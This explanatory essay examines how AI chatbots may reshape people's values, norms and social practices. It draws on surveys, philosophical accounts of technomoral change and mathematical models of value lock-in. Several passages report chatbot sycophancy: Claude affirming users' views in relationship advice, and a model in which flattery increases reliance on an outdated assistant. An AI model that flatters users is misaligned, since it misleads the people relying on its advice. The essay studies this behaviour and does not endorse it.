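# How AI systems may change human values and social practices, and how to detect the change during development

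## Values, social practices and the stages of AI development

People use AI systems for writing, decisions, advice and companionship. Most of these systems are chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They run on large language models, which are programs that learn to converse from enormous amounts of text. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have begun to study whether this use changes what people care about and how they live together, and whether developers could notice such a change before it spreads.

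Earlier technologies have also changed values and social practices. After the contraceptive pill arrived in the 1960s, women could put off having children while they trained for long careers. The share of women studying law and medicine rose steeply soon after unmarried women could get the pill, as van de Poel, Hopster and colleagues recount in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on socially disruptive technologies. Other social factors also contributed to the rise. People also began to marry later, including those who never took the pill. Philosophers use the term technomoral change for changes in moral beliefs and practices that technology helps bring about.

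### A dilemma taken to a chatbot

Suppose a woman's brother asks her for a loan when he hasn't repaid the last one. Some years ago she would have talked it over with an old friend. Now she types the whole story into a chatbot late at night, and within an hour she has decided to refuse.

She may have changed only her opinion. She was inclined to lend the money until the chatbot pointed out that her brother could get free debt advice, which she hadn't known. She still cares about the same things she did at dinner.

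A value is something a person treats as important across many situations, such as loyalty, achievement or privacy. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes values similarly, as abstract organising principles that guide long-term decisions. A value priority is the weight a person gives one value relative to others, and it can change temporarily or permanently. If a chatbot's replies to a woman focused on her savings and hardly mentioned her brother, security may have outweighed loyalty while she was reading them. To find out whether loyalty had become less important to her in the long term, a researcher would have to look at quite different decisions, such as whether she still gives up a weekend to help her mother move.

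A social norm is a shared expectation about what people in a group should do, backed by approval or disapproval. In this woman's circle, friends are expected to tell each other serious news, and anyone who hears it late has a right to be offended. The norm has changed if the friends stop taking offence, or if they come to find a midnight call about money inconsiderate when a chatbot would have been enough. She can't change the norm alone, because it consists of what the others expect.

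A social practice is a recurring, shared way of doing something, such as hiring, consoling a friend or reviewing a paper. Talking over a family quarrel with a friend is also a social practice. Both people know what is expected, and the one who gives up an evening to listen is owed a favor. Someone who talks to a chatbot one night instead breaks a personal habit, but the practice changes only when so many people do this that friends no longer expect the call.

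Restructuring means a lasting change in value priorities, norms or practices across a population, which excludes one person's change of mind or a widespread but brief fashion. A researcher would want to find the same pattern in many social groups, and again a year or two later. A month-long chatbot outage would be a good test, because it would show whether people started calling each other again. The term is neutral, since many people would consider some of these changes, such as later marriage and more women doctors, to be improvements.

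TU Delft's *How to incorporate changing values in new technology?* (2023) lists five types of value change, and a shift in priority is only one of them. Car designers, for example, once thought mainly of drivers and passengers, and now give the safety of other road users as much weight. New values can emerge, as sustainability did in the last century. An old value can become relevant to a technology, as health did to wind turbines. Lawmakers can turn a value into new requirements, as the EU did for animal welfare when it outlawed battery cages. People can also reinterpret a value, as with privacy, which used to concern one's own space and now mainly concerns one's data.

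Reinterpretation of a value is hard to detect by asking people to rank their values. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026) reports that 31% of surveyed Americans who use AI for social or personal purposes considered their chatbot a friend. Someone who gives friendship the same rank as five years ago, but now counts a chatbot among her friends, would show no change on a ranking.

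### Why habits, norms and values can move apart

The same survey shows that people's habits can differ from their preferences. Of these users, 53% agreed that they turn to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people. Asked whom they would rather have a conversation with, 59% chose friends and family, 27% valued both similarly and 11% chose AI. Because the two majorities overlap, at least 12% of the group turn to AI for such advice even though they prefer talking with friends and family. A preference about conversation isn't quite a value, but people can use a chatbot because it is available at midnight, costs little and spares them from imposing on a friend, without caring any less about their friends.

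A practice can also collapse while everyone's values stay the same. Suppose ten friends meet every Thursday to talk over their troubles, but differ in how much company they need to make the trip worthwhile. The first comes even if nobody else does, the second needs one other person there, the third needs two, and so on up to the tenth, who needs all nine others. Then the first starts taking her troubles to a chatbot and stays at home. The tenth now finds only eight others and drops out. The ninth, who needs eight, then finds seven and drops out too, and the rest follow one by one until nobody comes. All ten still value friendship as much as they did before, and nine of them never wanted a chatbot. The sociologist Mark Granovetter analysed cascades of this kind in 1978. In real groups, people's requirements are less evenly spaced, and many groups would stop shrinking after losing two or three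 members.

The example also shows how a practice can change for people who don't use the technology, as marriage did for women who never took the pill. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that about half of American adults do not use chatbots. Some of them are presumably the friends whom chatbot users used to call, and a study that recruits only users will miss them.

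People's behaviour can also differ from their opinions. *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) summarises a later Pew survey in which 39% of adults thought chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for loneliness, and 19% thought the reverse. People can think something is harmful without disapproving of those who do it, so this is only indirect evidence of a norm. If a norm against confiding in chatbots does exist, people confide in them despite it.

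### The development lifecycle

What researchers can learn about changes in values and social practices depends on the product's stage of development, because each stage offers different material to study. The stages run from the first idea to the replacement of one model by the next.

| Stage | What the developer does | What there is to study | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | Decides what the product is for and who will use it | Design documents, scenarios, the history of similar products | A system to observe |
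| Training | Adjusts the model using text and ratings of its answers | Training data, written rules for the model's behaviour, grading criteria, answers from early versions | Users |
| Testing before release | Probes a nearly finished model | Answers to prepared dilemmas, conversations with simulated users (language models playing a person), experiments with paid volunteers | People with their own reasons for using it |
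| Limited release | Gives the product to a small group | Real use, complaints, comparison with people still waiting for access | Effects on whole communities |
| General deployment | Opens the product to everyone | Conversation records, surveys, traces in public language and hiring | A comparison group that AI has not touched |
| Model update | Replaces one version with another | Old and new versions side by side, users' reactions to the switch | A way back to life before the first release |

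Testing can reveal volunteers' value priorities. Norms and practices need a population, so most direct evidence about them comes after general deployment, when the developer has already committed itself. Evidence from deployment can also inform the development of the next model. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that, in deployed conversations, the company's chatbot Claude was prone to sycophancy (affirming a user's views whether or not they deserve it) when people asked about relationships. The company's researchers built training material from the patterns they found, and in stress tests the next model's sycophancy rate was half its predecessor's. The two models also differed in other ways, so Anthropic doesn't attribute the drop to the new material alone.

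The AI lifecycle raises a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), now known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early in its life, a technology is easy to change, but nobody can foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. Once the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

In one TU Delft example, the designers of ride-sharing apps could see in advance that the apps needed to respect privacy and transparency. It became clear that the apps contributed to violence against women only once people were using them, and it took a while longer to add better driver screening, an emergency button and the option of sharing a trip with trusted contacts. TU Delft's other example is the internet, where an early design choice makes it difficult to meet a later need. Its designers built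 it to store information indefinitely, but many people would now rather be forgotten, and the system isn't set up for that.

One response is to move ethical reflection into early research and development, which van de Poel and colleagues call a main tenet of current ethics of technology. The first half of the dilemma limits this approach, because designers can only plan for effects that somebody has imagined. The second half applies a little differently to chatbots than to bridges or power stations, because a developer can replace a model within months but cannot restore the habits its users have dropped, such as phoning a friend. It is uncertain how entrenched the new habits are. When the Imagining the Digital Future Center asked its respondents how they would feel if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% said they would miss it a lot, 40% a bit and 36% not at all.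 These answers suggest that the habit is not yet hard for most of them to break, although people are poor at predicting such things.

### How researchers measure a change

Much of the evidence on AI and values comes from experiments, which share a few terms. Suppose researchers recruit 400 people and ask each to rate, from 0 to 100, how much loyalty to family counts in their decisions. The average rating is 60. The researchers then randomly assign 200 people to take their personal dilemmas to a chatbot for four weeks, while the other 200, the control group, carry on as before. At the end, the average rating is 55 among the chatbot users and 59 in the control group.

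Drawing lots, or random assignment, makes the groups alike on average in everything, including traits nobody thought to measure. If the researchers had instead compared people who already use chatbots with people who don't, the users might have been lonelier or less close to their families to begin with. The control group shows what would have happened without the chatbot. Its average fell by one point, perhaps because of something in the news or because people answer differently the second time, so the chatbot can account for only four points of its users' five-point drop.

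Whether four points is a lot depends on how much people differ. An effect size, written *d*, is the difference between the two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores (the standard deviation). If that spread is 20 points, *d* is 4 ÷ 20, or 0.2. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. A small effect can still matter because it changes how many people have very low or very high scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 16 in 100 people in the control group rate loyalty below 39, compared with about 21 in 100 chatbot users.

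Chance alone would produce a gap of four points or more in about one in twenty experiments of this size. With 50 people per group, it would do so in about one in three, which is a reason to distrust small studies. Chance gaps are also why researchers preregister their studies, publishing their hypothesis, main measure and method of analysis before they see the data. A team that tested twenty unrelated values would have a 64% chance of finding at least one equally convincing gap, even if the chatbot did nothing. If the team has named loyalty as its main measure beforehand, it can't replace it with one of the other nineteen after seeing the results.

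A longitudinal study measures the same people repeatedly over time. If the researchers came back two months after the experiment and found averages of 58 and 59, most of the effect would have faded, and it would not count as restructuring. Changes too slight to see in one session can also add up over months. Mitchell and colleagues argue that tests of chatbots have concentrated on single sessions and so overlook this accumulation. Long studies also have problems. The randomised trials that Mitchell and colleagues review last from three to twelve weeks, participants drop out, and people who know they are being recorded may not talk to a chatbot as they would at home. If the people who drop out are mainly those the chatbot annoyed, the results will overstate its influence.

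Experiments that randomly assign individuals can miss changes in norms and practices because both groups live in the same society. If everybody's friends have stopped expecting calls, the loss affects both groups equally and doesn't show up in the difference between their averages. To detect it, researchers would have to randomly assign whole schools, workplaces or towns, or find an event that affected some populations but not others.

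### How many people ask AI for advice

CTV News reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the total at 1.2 billion by the end of September. Gottfried and colleagues surveyed 5,119 U.S. adults in February 2026 and found that about a quarter use chatbots daily.

Much of this use is personal in a broad sense. According to OpenAI research reported by Marketplace (2025), 70% of ChatGPT conversations were about private life, up from half in the product's early days. The largest category was practical guidance, which includes workout routines and grocery lists as well as more serious matters.

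Estimates of how many people use chatbots for personal advice and support vary with the question asked. Gottfried and colleagues found that one in ten American adults use chatbots for emotional support. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports one in five among adults under 30. The Imagining the Digital Future Center found that 27% of adult internet users use chatbots for social and personal purposes, but it counted anyone who had used one for amusement in the past six months. Of that group, 53% seek advice about difficult situations with other people, which is about one in seven adult internet users and a fairer comparison. The methods statement of *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) gives a margin of error of 3.7 points for the 1,000 people who answered the full questionnaire. Those people came from an online panel, whereas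 Pew selects its panel members at random, so Pew's figures are the safer guide to the country as a whole.

Anthropic took a million conversations with Claude from March and April 2026, filtered them for unique users, which left 639,000, and used a classifier to find those in which someone asked what they should do in their own life. About 38,000 qualified, or 6%. Of these, 27% were about health, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance. The share of people who ever ask for such advice must be higher, since someone who asks for it in one conversation out of thirty would usually appear in the sample asking about something else.

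In 22% of the guidance conversations, people mentioned having also sought support from family, friends, professionals or other digital sources. Some told Claude they came to it because they could not reach or afford a professional, so for them the chatbot may not have replaced anyone. Anthropic's researchers point out that they can't tell from transcripts whom a person would otherwise have asked, or therefore how many of these conversations replaced a call to a friend.

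## Philosophical accounts of how technology changes morality

If many people take their family quarrels to a chatbot instead of a friend, that habit could change what they consider good or right. Philosophers have several accounts of how such technomoral change happens, without assuming that the new beliefs are better or worse than the old ones.

John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra list six mechanisms. Two of them concern decisions, three concern relationships and one concerns perception.

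### Six mechanisms

Technology changes morality most obviously by changing people's options. Mechanical ventilators allowed doctors to keep a body functioning after the brain had stopped working, which preserved organs for transplant. Doctors then had to ask whether it was right to keep someone on a machine for a stranger's benefit, and most ethicists came to accept it, preferably with prior consent. With AI, a widow can have a chatbot imitate her late husband using his old messages, and her children may wonder whether he would have agreed. New options also remove excuses. Before mobile phones, people didn't have to explain why they couldn't be reached on a walk.

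Technology also changes how much effort, risk or money an existing option involves. By one estimate, effective contraception cut the risk of an unwanted pregnancy from over 85% a year to under 5%, and sex before marriage lost much of its stigma. Chatbots have made it easier to cheat at school, since a student who wanted someone else to write an essay used to need money and an accomplice. Technology can also make an option riskier. A girl who breaks the rules of a strict religious community now has to worry that someone will film her. Danaher and Sætra hypothesize that technology may tend to reduce the immediate burdens of a choice and increase the later ones, as air travel did.

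A third mechanism is that technology makes new relationships possible. Modern transport lets a gay teenager in a conservative village move to a city with a large gay community. AI lets people form relationships with partners that aren't human. Some philosophers think these relationships can be as valuable as friendships between people, or valuable in a different way. Sætra argues that love for a robot is deficient because it rests on power, convenience and control instead of mutual respect. People also have to decide what they owe such a partner, for example whether it is wrong to insult a companion chatbot.

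Within existing relationships, technology changes what people expect of each other. Washing machines saved women hours of work, and on one account this led people to expect women to have careers. Sceptics reply that families began to expect cleaner clothes, so women did more washing. A manager who knows that a chatbot can draft a report in minutes may expect an employee to finish one by the evening. Friends may come to expect you to ask a chatbot before ringing them at midnight.

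Technology can also change the balance of power between people. The sociologist Stephen Barley studied American car dealers, whose salespeople used to lie frequently and press customers to buy the same day. Once customers could compare prices online and end a negotiation by hanging up, the salespeople became more honest. A chatbot can help a tenant in a similar way when she has to answer a letter from her landlord's lawyer. But the landlord can use one too, and both then depend on the company that runs it.

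The last mechanism is perception. Ultrasound scans show a foetus as a separate individual and a possible patient. This strengthened some parents' belief that the foetus was a child in need of protection, while others came to see its illnesses as something they could choose to prevent. People who take the computer seriously as a model of the mind may see hesitation or inconsistency as a malfunction. PsyPost's *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* reports research finding that interacting with emotionally intelligent machines can make people see others as more machine-like.

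One product can set off all six mechanisms, and their effects can spread to other parts of life. The economist Marina Adshade argues that contraception first made sex before marriage more acceptable. Some unmarried couples didn't use it, or it failed, so more children were born outside marriage. As these births became common, the stigma against unmarried motherhood faded too.

### Truth and trust

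Shortly before ChatGPT's release, Danaher and Sætra applied this kind of analysis to truth and trust. They argued that technology can make a value harder to obtain, encourage people to substitute another value for it, make it seem scarcer and therefore more precious, and shift power to those who control access to it.

Generative AI, which produces text, images and sound on request, could change how much people value truth and how easily they can find it. Suppose a video shows a mayor taking a bribe. Making a convincing fake once took a film crew and now takes minutes, but checking the video may still take an expert. Many viewers will give up and believe whatever suits their side, substituting loyalty for truth. A sycophantic chatbot offers another substitute, reassurance. Other viewers may value truth more because it has become harder to find, and the experts who can recognise fakes will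 gain influence. But chatbots make many truths easier to find, such as what a tax form means or whether two medicines are safe together. The overall effect probably differs between contested political questions and everyday practical ones.

Trust is more than reliance. People rely on a dishwasher, but they trust a friend because they believe she wishes them well or keeps her word, and trusting her also shows respect. A tourist with a map on his phone no longer needs to trust a passer-by. Likewise, the woman whose brother wants a loan has less need to trust her old friend if a chatbot gives equally good advice. But if she calls the friend anyway, she shows her more respect than the same call used to. She may also have shifted some of her trust to the company that trains the chatbot, whose work she can't inspect.

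The two effects can work against each other. Someone who believes chatbots spread falsehoods will hesitate to rely on them and may go back to friends and professionals.

### Situations that existing values do not settle

The six mechanisms are ways technology puts pressure on morality. Ibo van de Poel and Olya Kudina try to explain why people respond by revising their values. They build on the American philosopher John Dewey (1859–1952) and treat values as tools that people use to judge situations, carry over from earlier experience and partly share with others.

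Technology sometimes creates situations in which these tools don't work. Dewey called a situation indeterminate when it feels wrong but nobody can yet say what the problem is. Suppose a man is moved by a friend's letter of condolence and then learns that a chatbot wrote it. He is hurt, but he can't accuse his friend of lying, because the friend really was sorry. They talk it over and decide that sincerity, at least in grief, means finding your own words, however clumsy. Dewey called this process inquiry. People work out what is troubling them, try a solution and see whether the unease goes away, and their values may change in doing so.

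Van de Poel and Kudina distinguish three results. In value dynamism, people reinterpret a value for the case at hand but don't apply the new interpretation to other cases. In their example, Jane is very hungry and has four slices of bread to share with her brother Bob. Fairness seems to require two each, but she decides that three for her and one for him is fair, because one would satisfy him. The condolence letter is also an example of value dynamism if the two friends never apply their conclusion to anything else. Public arguments about privacy after the launch of Google Glass, a pair of spectacles with a camera, were mainly value dynamism too.

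Value adaptation occurs when a new interpretation of a value carries over to other situations and spreads. Because old material stayed available on the internet, a teacher could lose her job over an old photograph with bottles of alcohol. More and more people asked for such material to be removed. In 2014 the EU's highest court ruled in favour of Mario Costeja González, a Spaniard who wanted Google to stop linking his name to an old newspaper notice about his debts. Privacy now included some control over how long information about a person's past remains easy to find. The idea wasn't entirely new, as British law had allowed some criminal convictions to lapse since 1974. Van de Poel and Kudina acknowledge that the case could also be classified as dynamism or emergence.

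Value emergence occurs when no existing value resolves the unease, and a new one forms. German foresters had a word for sustainability in 1713, but the idea was a local answer to a shortage of timber. In the twentieth century, pesticides, nuclear accidents and worries about the limits of growth raised similar problems worldwide. Neither prosperity nor conservation could resolve them, because people wanted development that could continue. By the time of a 1987 United Nations report, sustainability was becoming a general standard. AI may be producing a value of this kind. Some people want a human to judge their case or write their song even if a machine would do it equally well, and this wish could grow into a general value or disappear within a decade.

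People can also give a value more or less weight without reinterpreting it. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, health and safety gained importance relative to privacy and democracy, but part of this shift later reversed, and that part would not count as restructuring.

### Disrupted concepts

Before ventilators, a person's heart, breathing and brain stopped at about the same time, so doctors could call someone dead without deciding which of the three mattered. Ventilators forced them to decide. Philip Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel examined this case, the contraceptive pill and the early pregnancy test. They argue that earlier accounts of technomoral change neglect moral uncertainty and so don't fully explain why technology is so disruptive. People may no longer know which rule applies, and familiar words such as "dead" or "pregnant" can need reinterpreting.

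*Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, a reply to Danaher and Sætra, adds that concepts shape how a technology affects morality. On this view, the ventilator changed the morality of transplants through the concept of brain death, much as new reproductive technologies worked through the concept of reproductive autonomy. The authors call this second-order mediation, because it acts on the decisional, relational and perceptual effects that Danaher and Sætra described. Conceptual mediation helps explain why the same machine can have different consequences in different places. A Harvard committee proposed a definition of brain death in 1968, but Japan didn't pass a law allowing transplants from brain-dead donors until 1997, although its hospitals had ventilators throughout that period.

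The meaning of "friend" may be changing in a similar way, since almost a third of the Americans who use AI socially already call a chatbot a friend. A chatbot may qualify if a friend is someone who listens, but probably not if a friend is someone you can let down. A school that wants to know whether a child has friends will have to choose between these meanings.

### Moral revolutions

Technology can also contribute to moral change on a much larger scale. *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs* (Hopster, Arora and colleagues, 2022) defines a technomoral revolution as a radical change in a society's morally significant practices in which technology plays a noteworthy role. The paper rejects technological determinism, the view that a society's technology determines its culture, and describes five roles that technology can play alongside other causes. Technology can make new actions possible, change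 their benefits and drawbacks, unsettle old norms, create conditions in which new norms last, and serve as a tool for activists or their opponents.

Duelling shows how a technology can unsettle a norm. British gentlemen had defended their honour with swords, which took years of training that few people outside the aristocracy had. During the eighteenth century pistols replaced swords, and a merchant could fire a pistol as well as an aristocrat could. Duels became less deadly because early pistols were so inaccurate. But aristocrats valued duelling partly because it was exclusive, and it began to seem vulgar as the middle class took it up. By the mid-nineteenth century it had died out in Britain.

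The plough, by contrast, helped fix norms in place. Ploughing takes upper-body strength and is hard to combine with childcare, so men tended to plough while women worked at home. Men and women shared the work more evenly when they farmed with hoes and digging sticks. Hopster and colleagues draw on work by the economists Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn, who compared the descendants of both kinds of society. Descendants of plough-using societies have less equal attitudes to gender today, and fewer of the women have jobs, own firms or sit in parliament. The differences are small, but they remain after allowing for income, religion, family structure and other factors. Customs such as dowries, which made daughters expensive, probably helped the norms outlast the conditions that produced them.

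The contraceptive pill was developed partly as a means to an existing goal. Margaret Sanger, an American birth-control campaigner, helped to fund the research because she wanted women to be free to enjoy sex without risking pregnancy. The proportion of Americans who considered premarital sex "not wrong at all" rose from 29% in the early 1970s to 55% in the 2010s.

Technology is still changing how people treat and think about farm animals. Activists have used hidden cameras to show how the animals suffer, while antibiotics and vaccines have made factory farming possible. In a 2015 poll, almost a third of Americans wanted animals to have the same rights as people, yet meat consumption in North America and Europe has been rising since the 1960s. If meat grown from cells becomes cheap and tasty, people could act on concerns they already have without giving up much. The practice would then change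 first, and people might condemn factory farming more strongly once they no longer depended on it.

### Whether people become more like machines

A 2026 paper in *AI & Society* proposes that machines might directly change people's manners and sense of self. The researchers call this "robotoid humanness", according to the University of Birmingham's summary, *Interacting with customer service AI can make people act more like robots*. People unconsciously imitate those they talk to. Customer service robots imitate people, and the more advanced ones adapt to each customer. The researchers suggest that after many such exchanges, customers may adopt the robot's way of communicating and come to see themselves differently.

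Suppose a man learns that a company's chatbot handles "refund, order late" better than a polite explanation. IBM's *Are chatbots changing how you talk* points out that if the blunt message gets him the refund, bluntness starts to feel like the right way to talk. He may then use the same tone with a waiter.

This is a theory, although the university announced that the researchers had "found" the effect. According to Politis' *Could Artificial Intelligence Be Changing the Way We Communicate?*, they ran no experiment and didn't follow users over time. IBM likewise reports that the researchers measured nothing but offered propositions for others to test. The research on seeing other people as machine-like concerns perception, so it doesn't show that anyone's conduct changes. One obvious reason to doubt the effect is that people talk to babies and dogs in special ways without talking to their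 colleagues like that. A fair test would randomly assign some customers to chatbots and others to human staff for several months, and compare how the two groups speak to a stranger.

### Whether values are in the technology

All these accounts give technology a part in moral change, and some philosophers think this wrongly attributes values to technology. Joseph Pitt, an American philosopher, argued that only people have values. Langdon Winner, a political theorist, had argued that the low bridges over Long Island's parkways kept buses, and therefore poorer and Black New Yorkers, away from the public beaches. Pitt replied that anyone who inspects such a bridge finds stone and a roadway, but no values. Buses were banned from the parkways anyway, which also weakens Winner's example.

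The usual reply is that an object can favour some actions without having aims of its own. An object's affordances are the actions it makes possible or likely for a particular user. Hopster and colleagues explain that these depend on the user and the circumstances as well as the object. A sword allowed a trained aristocrat to defend his honour but was little use to a grocer. Values and technology can therefore shape each other. Sanger's values influenced the development of the pill, which then influenced the values of people who had never heard of her.

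Pitt can accept most of this and still insist that every value involved belongs to a person. The disagreement is narrower for chatbots than for bridges, because developers write down how a model should behave and train it accordingly. If a chatbot always recommends caution, somebody chose that pattern or failed to notice it, whether or not we call caution the chatbot's value. Users may become more cautious in response, or they may get annoyed and ignore the advice, and we can't tell which from the developer's rules.

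### What would count against these accounts

The accounts explain past cases well, partly because they allow for many outcomes. If truth becomes harder to find, people may stop caring about it or may value it more. Danaher and Sætra expect some of each, so neither result would prove them wrong. They present their mechanisms as a framework and don't claim that the list is complete or that one mechanism matters more than another. To make a prediction from the framework, a researcher would have to say in advance who will react in which way. For example, she could predict that teachers in schools that allow chatbots will become more tolerant of unacknowledged help within two years, and she would be wrong if they became stricter.

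Van de Poel and Kudina's account is easier to falsify because it specifies an order of events, in which unease comes first, then inquiry, then a change in values. A researcher could look for complaints and arguments before the change. If values often shifted without them, unease could not be the main cause. This could happen with chatbots, since an agreeable chatbot might gradually change a person's priorities without ever making her uncomfortable.

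Hopster and colleagues chose cases in which technology already seemed important, so the cases can't show how often it matters. Finding that out would require listing technologies that greatly changed what people could do, or the money, effort or risk involved, and only then checking what happened to morality. Technology's role in some of the chosen cases is also uncertain. The historian Robert Shoemaker found that the great majority of London duellists were still gentlemen in the late eighteenth century, although the share of others had grown. He attributes the decline of duelling to gentler ideals of manhood and to new ways of defending a reputation, such as statements in newspapers. Historians also describe an earlier sexual revolution in the 1920s, long before the pill, though some say other contraceptives played a large part in it.

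The plough is the best-tested case, because the comparison between societies might have found no difference. Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn also used the suitability of the land for ploughing to check that the plough influenced the norms rather than the reverse. But nobody knows what the norms were before the plough arrived, so the evidence shows only that societies ended up different, not that an equal society became unequal. A similar study of AI would need populations that adopted it at different times for reasons unrelated to their values.

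## Mathematical models and simulated users

Such a study would take years, but developers must decide sooner how quickly an assistant should adapt to its user, or whether to train it on users' approval. Mathematical models and simulations give faster answers. They show what would happen if certain assumptions about people were true, and some of their conclusions depend heavily on a single assumption.

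### A person, an assistant and a changing environment

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, July 2026) models a society in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. The paper focuses mainly on value lock-in, a state in which values stop adapting because the systems people rely on keep returning people to earlier values.

The model places a single value, such as how far a woman puts her own savings ahead of lending to relatives, on a scale from −1 to 1. It tracks three positions on this scale. *V* is the woman's own position, *M* is her assistant's estimate of it, and *E* is the position that would serve her best in present circumstances. Where nobody has a pension or a bank account, relatives are the only insurance, so *E* lies near the lending end. As pensions and banks spread, *E* moves towards the savings end.

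At each step the assistant updates its estimate, and the woman's own position changes too:

*M*(next) = *M* + λ(*V* − *M*)

*V*(next) = *V* + α(*M* − *V*) + *w*<sub>learn</sub>(*E* − *V*)

Here λ (lambda) is how fast the assistant learns, α (alpha) is how strongly it influences her, and *w*<sub>learn</sub> is how fast she learns from experience. The example leaves out two parts of the full rule, some random wandering and a pull towards her friends' values. When everyone faces the same environment, friends don't affect the population's average lag, because they only pull each other towards the middle.

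The paper's defaults are 0.1 for α, 0.1 for λ and 0.05 for *w*<sub>learn</sub>, with an environment that moves 0.002 per step. Suppose it always moves in the same direction. Eventually all three positions move at the same speed. The assistant closes a tenth of its gap to the woman at each step, so it must be 0.02 behind her to move 0.002. Its influence pulls her back by a tenth of that 0.02, which is another 0.002. To keep up she has to learn 0.004 per step from experience, and since she closes a twentieth of her gap to the environment each time, that gap must be 0.08. Without the assistant she would need to learn only 0.002 per step, and the gap would be 0.04. In general,

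lag = (α + λ) / (λ × *w*<sub>learn</sub>) × drift

The assistant has doubled her lag, but she is unlikely to notice, because its advice differs from her own values by only 0.02 when she compares them. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. In their model, the chance that she uses the assistant depends only on how close its advice is to her values, and at a difference of 0.02 that chance is 99.8%.

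The harm is small at these settings. By the paper's measure of how well her values suit her circumstances, she gets 98.7% of the best possible result when she acts for herself. She would get 99.7% if the assistant had never influenced her.

### Faster learning and sycophancy

The lag depends strongly on how fast the assistant learns. The table varies only λ and leaves the other parameters at their defaults. The last column adds sycophancy, modeled here as hiding 90% of the squared difference between user and assistant.

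| Assistant's learning rate (λ) | User's lag behind the environment | Assistant's lag behind the user | Chance of use | Chance of use with sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 82% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.048 | 0.004 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

An assistant that learns very fast does almost no damage, because it holds hardly any old values to pull the user back to. Such an assistant might be hard to build, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that rapid adjustment could make its behaviour swing back and forth.

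Sycophancy makes people use an out-of-date assistant more, but it doesn't increase their lag. This is an odd feature of the equations, which give the assistant the same influence on people however often they use it. Sycophancy still does harm because people hand over more tasks, and the assistant carries these out according to *M*, which is further behind than they are. If the assistant's influence grew with use, the lag in the first row would be about 0.37 without sycophancy and 0.43 with it.

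The model can also represent a sudden change, such as a new law or an economic crash. With the default settings, a user closes half of the resulting gap in about 25 steps, compared with 14 without the assistant's influence. If that influence is five times as strong, closing half the gap takes about 80 steps. Tomašev and colleagues describe users under such strong influence as trapped, but their simulation stopped 120 steps after the shock, when, by their equations, more than a third of the gap would still remain. They also prove that the gap always closes eventually after a single shock. In the basic model, therefore, lock-in slows change but does not stop it permanently. If the environment stops moving, the assistant catches up with the user and its influence disappears.

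Slow change matters more if institutions follow public opinion. In one extension of the model, people partly shape their environment, so their slowness to adapt also slows changes in the environment. If institutions adapt to people as fast as people learn from experience, society moves at half the speed that outside pressures alone would produce. The assistants' influence reduces that fraction to a third.

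### How much depends on the assumptions

In the model, each environment has a best set of values, and any distance from them counts as a loss. By this measure, the woman in the example who keeps lending to her brother after pensions arrive is behind the times, though she may never have meant the loans as insurance. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that an environment can also change for the worse, for instance by eroding human rights, and that attachment to older values might then protect people. The equations can measure how far someone's values are from the best set for her environment, but whether she ought to change them is a separate moral question.

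The assumption of constant drift matters even more. The formula assumes that the environment moves in a straight line, but in the paper's simulations it moves in a new random direction at each step. It often doubles back, so people don't have to go as far to stay near it. With the same defaults, and again leaving out friends and random exploration, the typical lag is about 0.0064 without the assistant and 0.0085 with it. The assistant now adds a third to the lag instead of doubling it, and both figures are far below 0.04. The paper presents the straight-line result as a lower bound, but that holds only if the environment has a steady average direction, which is true of some changes, such as the ageing of a population, but often not of fashions in manners.

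The equations also assume that an assistant always pulls people towards their own past values. This assumption nearly guarantees one of the paper's main results, that more influence always means a larger total error. But a real chatbot can tell the woman how her pension works or what happened to other people who lent money to relatives. If this doubled the speed at which she learned from experience, her lag would fall back to 0.04, the same as without the assistant. Real chatbots can also move people away from long-held beliefs, as in an experiment on conspiracy theories that Tomašev and colleagues cite.

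Influence may also come from the developer, who trains the model on written principles. In an appendix, the researchers add a fixed set of developer values that influences every assistant. Suppose two communities are best served by opposite positions, +1 and −1, and the developer's position is 0. If the developer's values count as much as the user's in each assistant's updates, the communities settle at +0.5 and −0.5, even if they never interact. Unlike the pull of the past, this effect continues when the environment stops changing.

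The researchers didn't estimate any of these numbers from data, and a step has no fixed length, so twenty-five steps could be a month or a generation. The model is more useful for showing developers what to measure than for predicting how much values will shift. For example, they could measure how long an assistant takes to notice that a user has changed her mind.

### When everyone consults the same adviser

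The DeepMind model gives each person a separate assistant. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) instead studies a single AI system that learns from all its users and advises all of them.

Suppose 100 people are trying to estimate how often family loans get repaid. Each tells a chatbot what they think, based on their own experience. The chatbot combines the answers and reports the result, which everyone treats as new evidence even though it already includes their own opinion. They become more confident, the chatbot learns from their greater confidence, and they count the same experiences again in the next round.

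Whether this does lasting damage depends on how much the AI and its users trust each other. The group eventually reaches the truth if the number of users, multiplied by the weight the AI gives each user's belief and the weight each user gives the AI's, is 1 or less. If the product is above 1, early errors grow faster than new evidence can correct them, and the group becomes very confident in a wrong answer. With 100 users, this happens when both weights are just above 0.1. Qiu and colleagues point out that a very large number of users doesn't guarantee lock-in, because people may give less weight to a poll of millions than to a talk with five friends.

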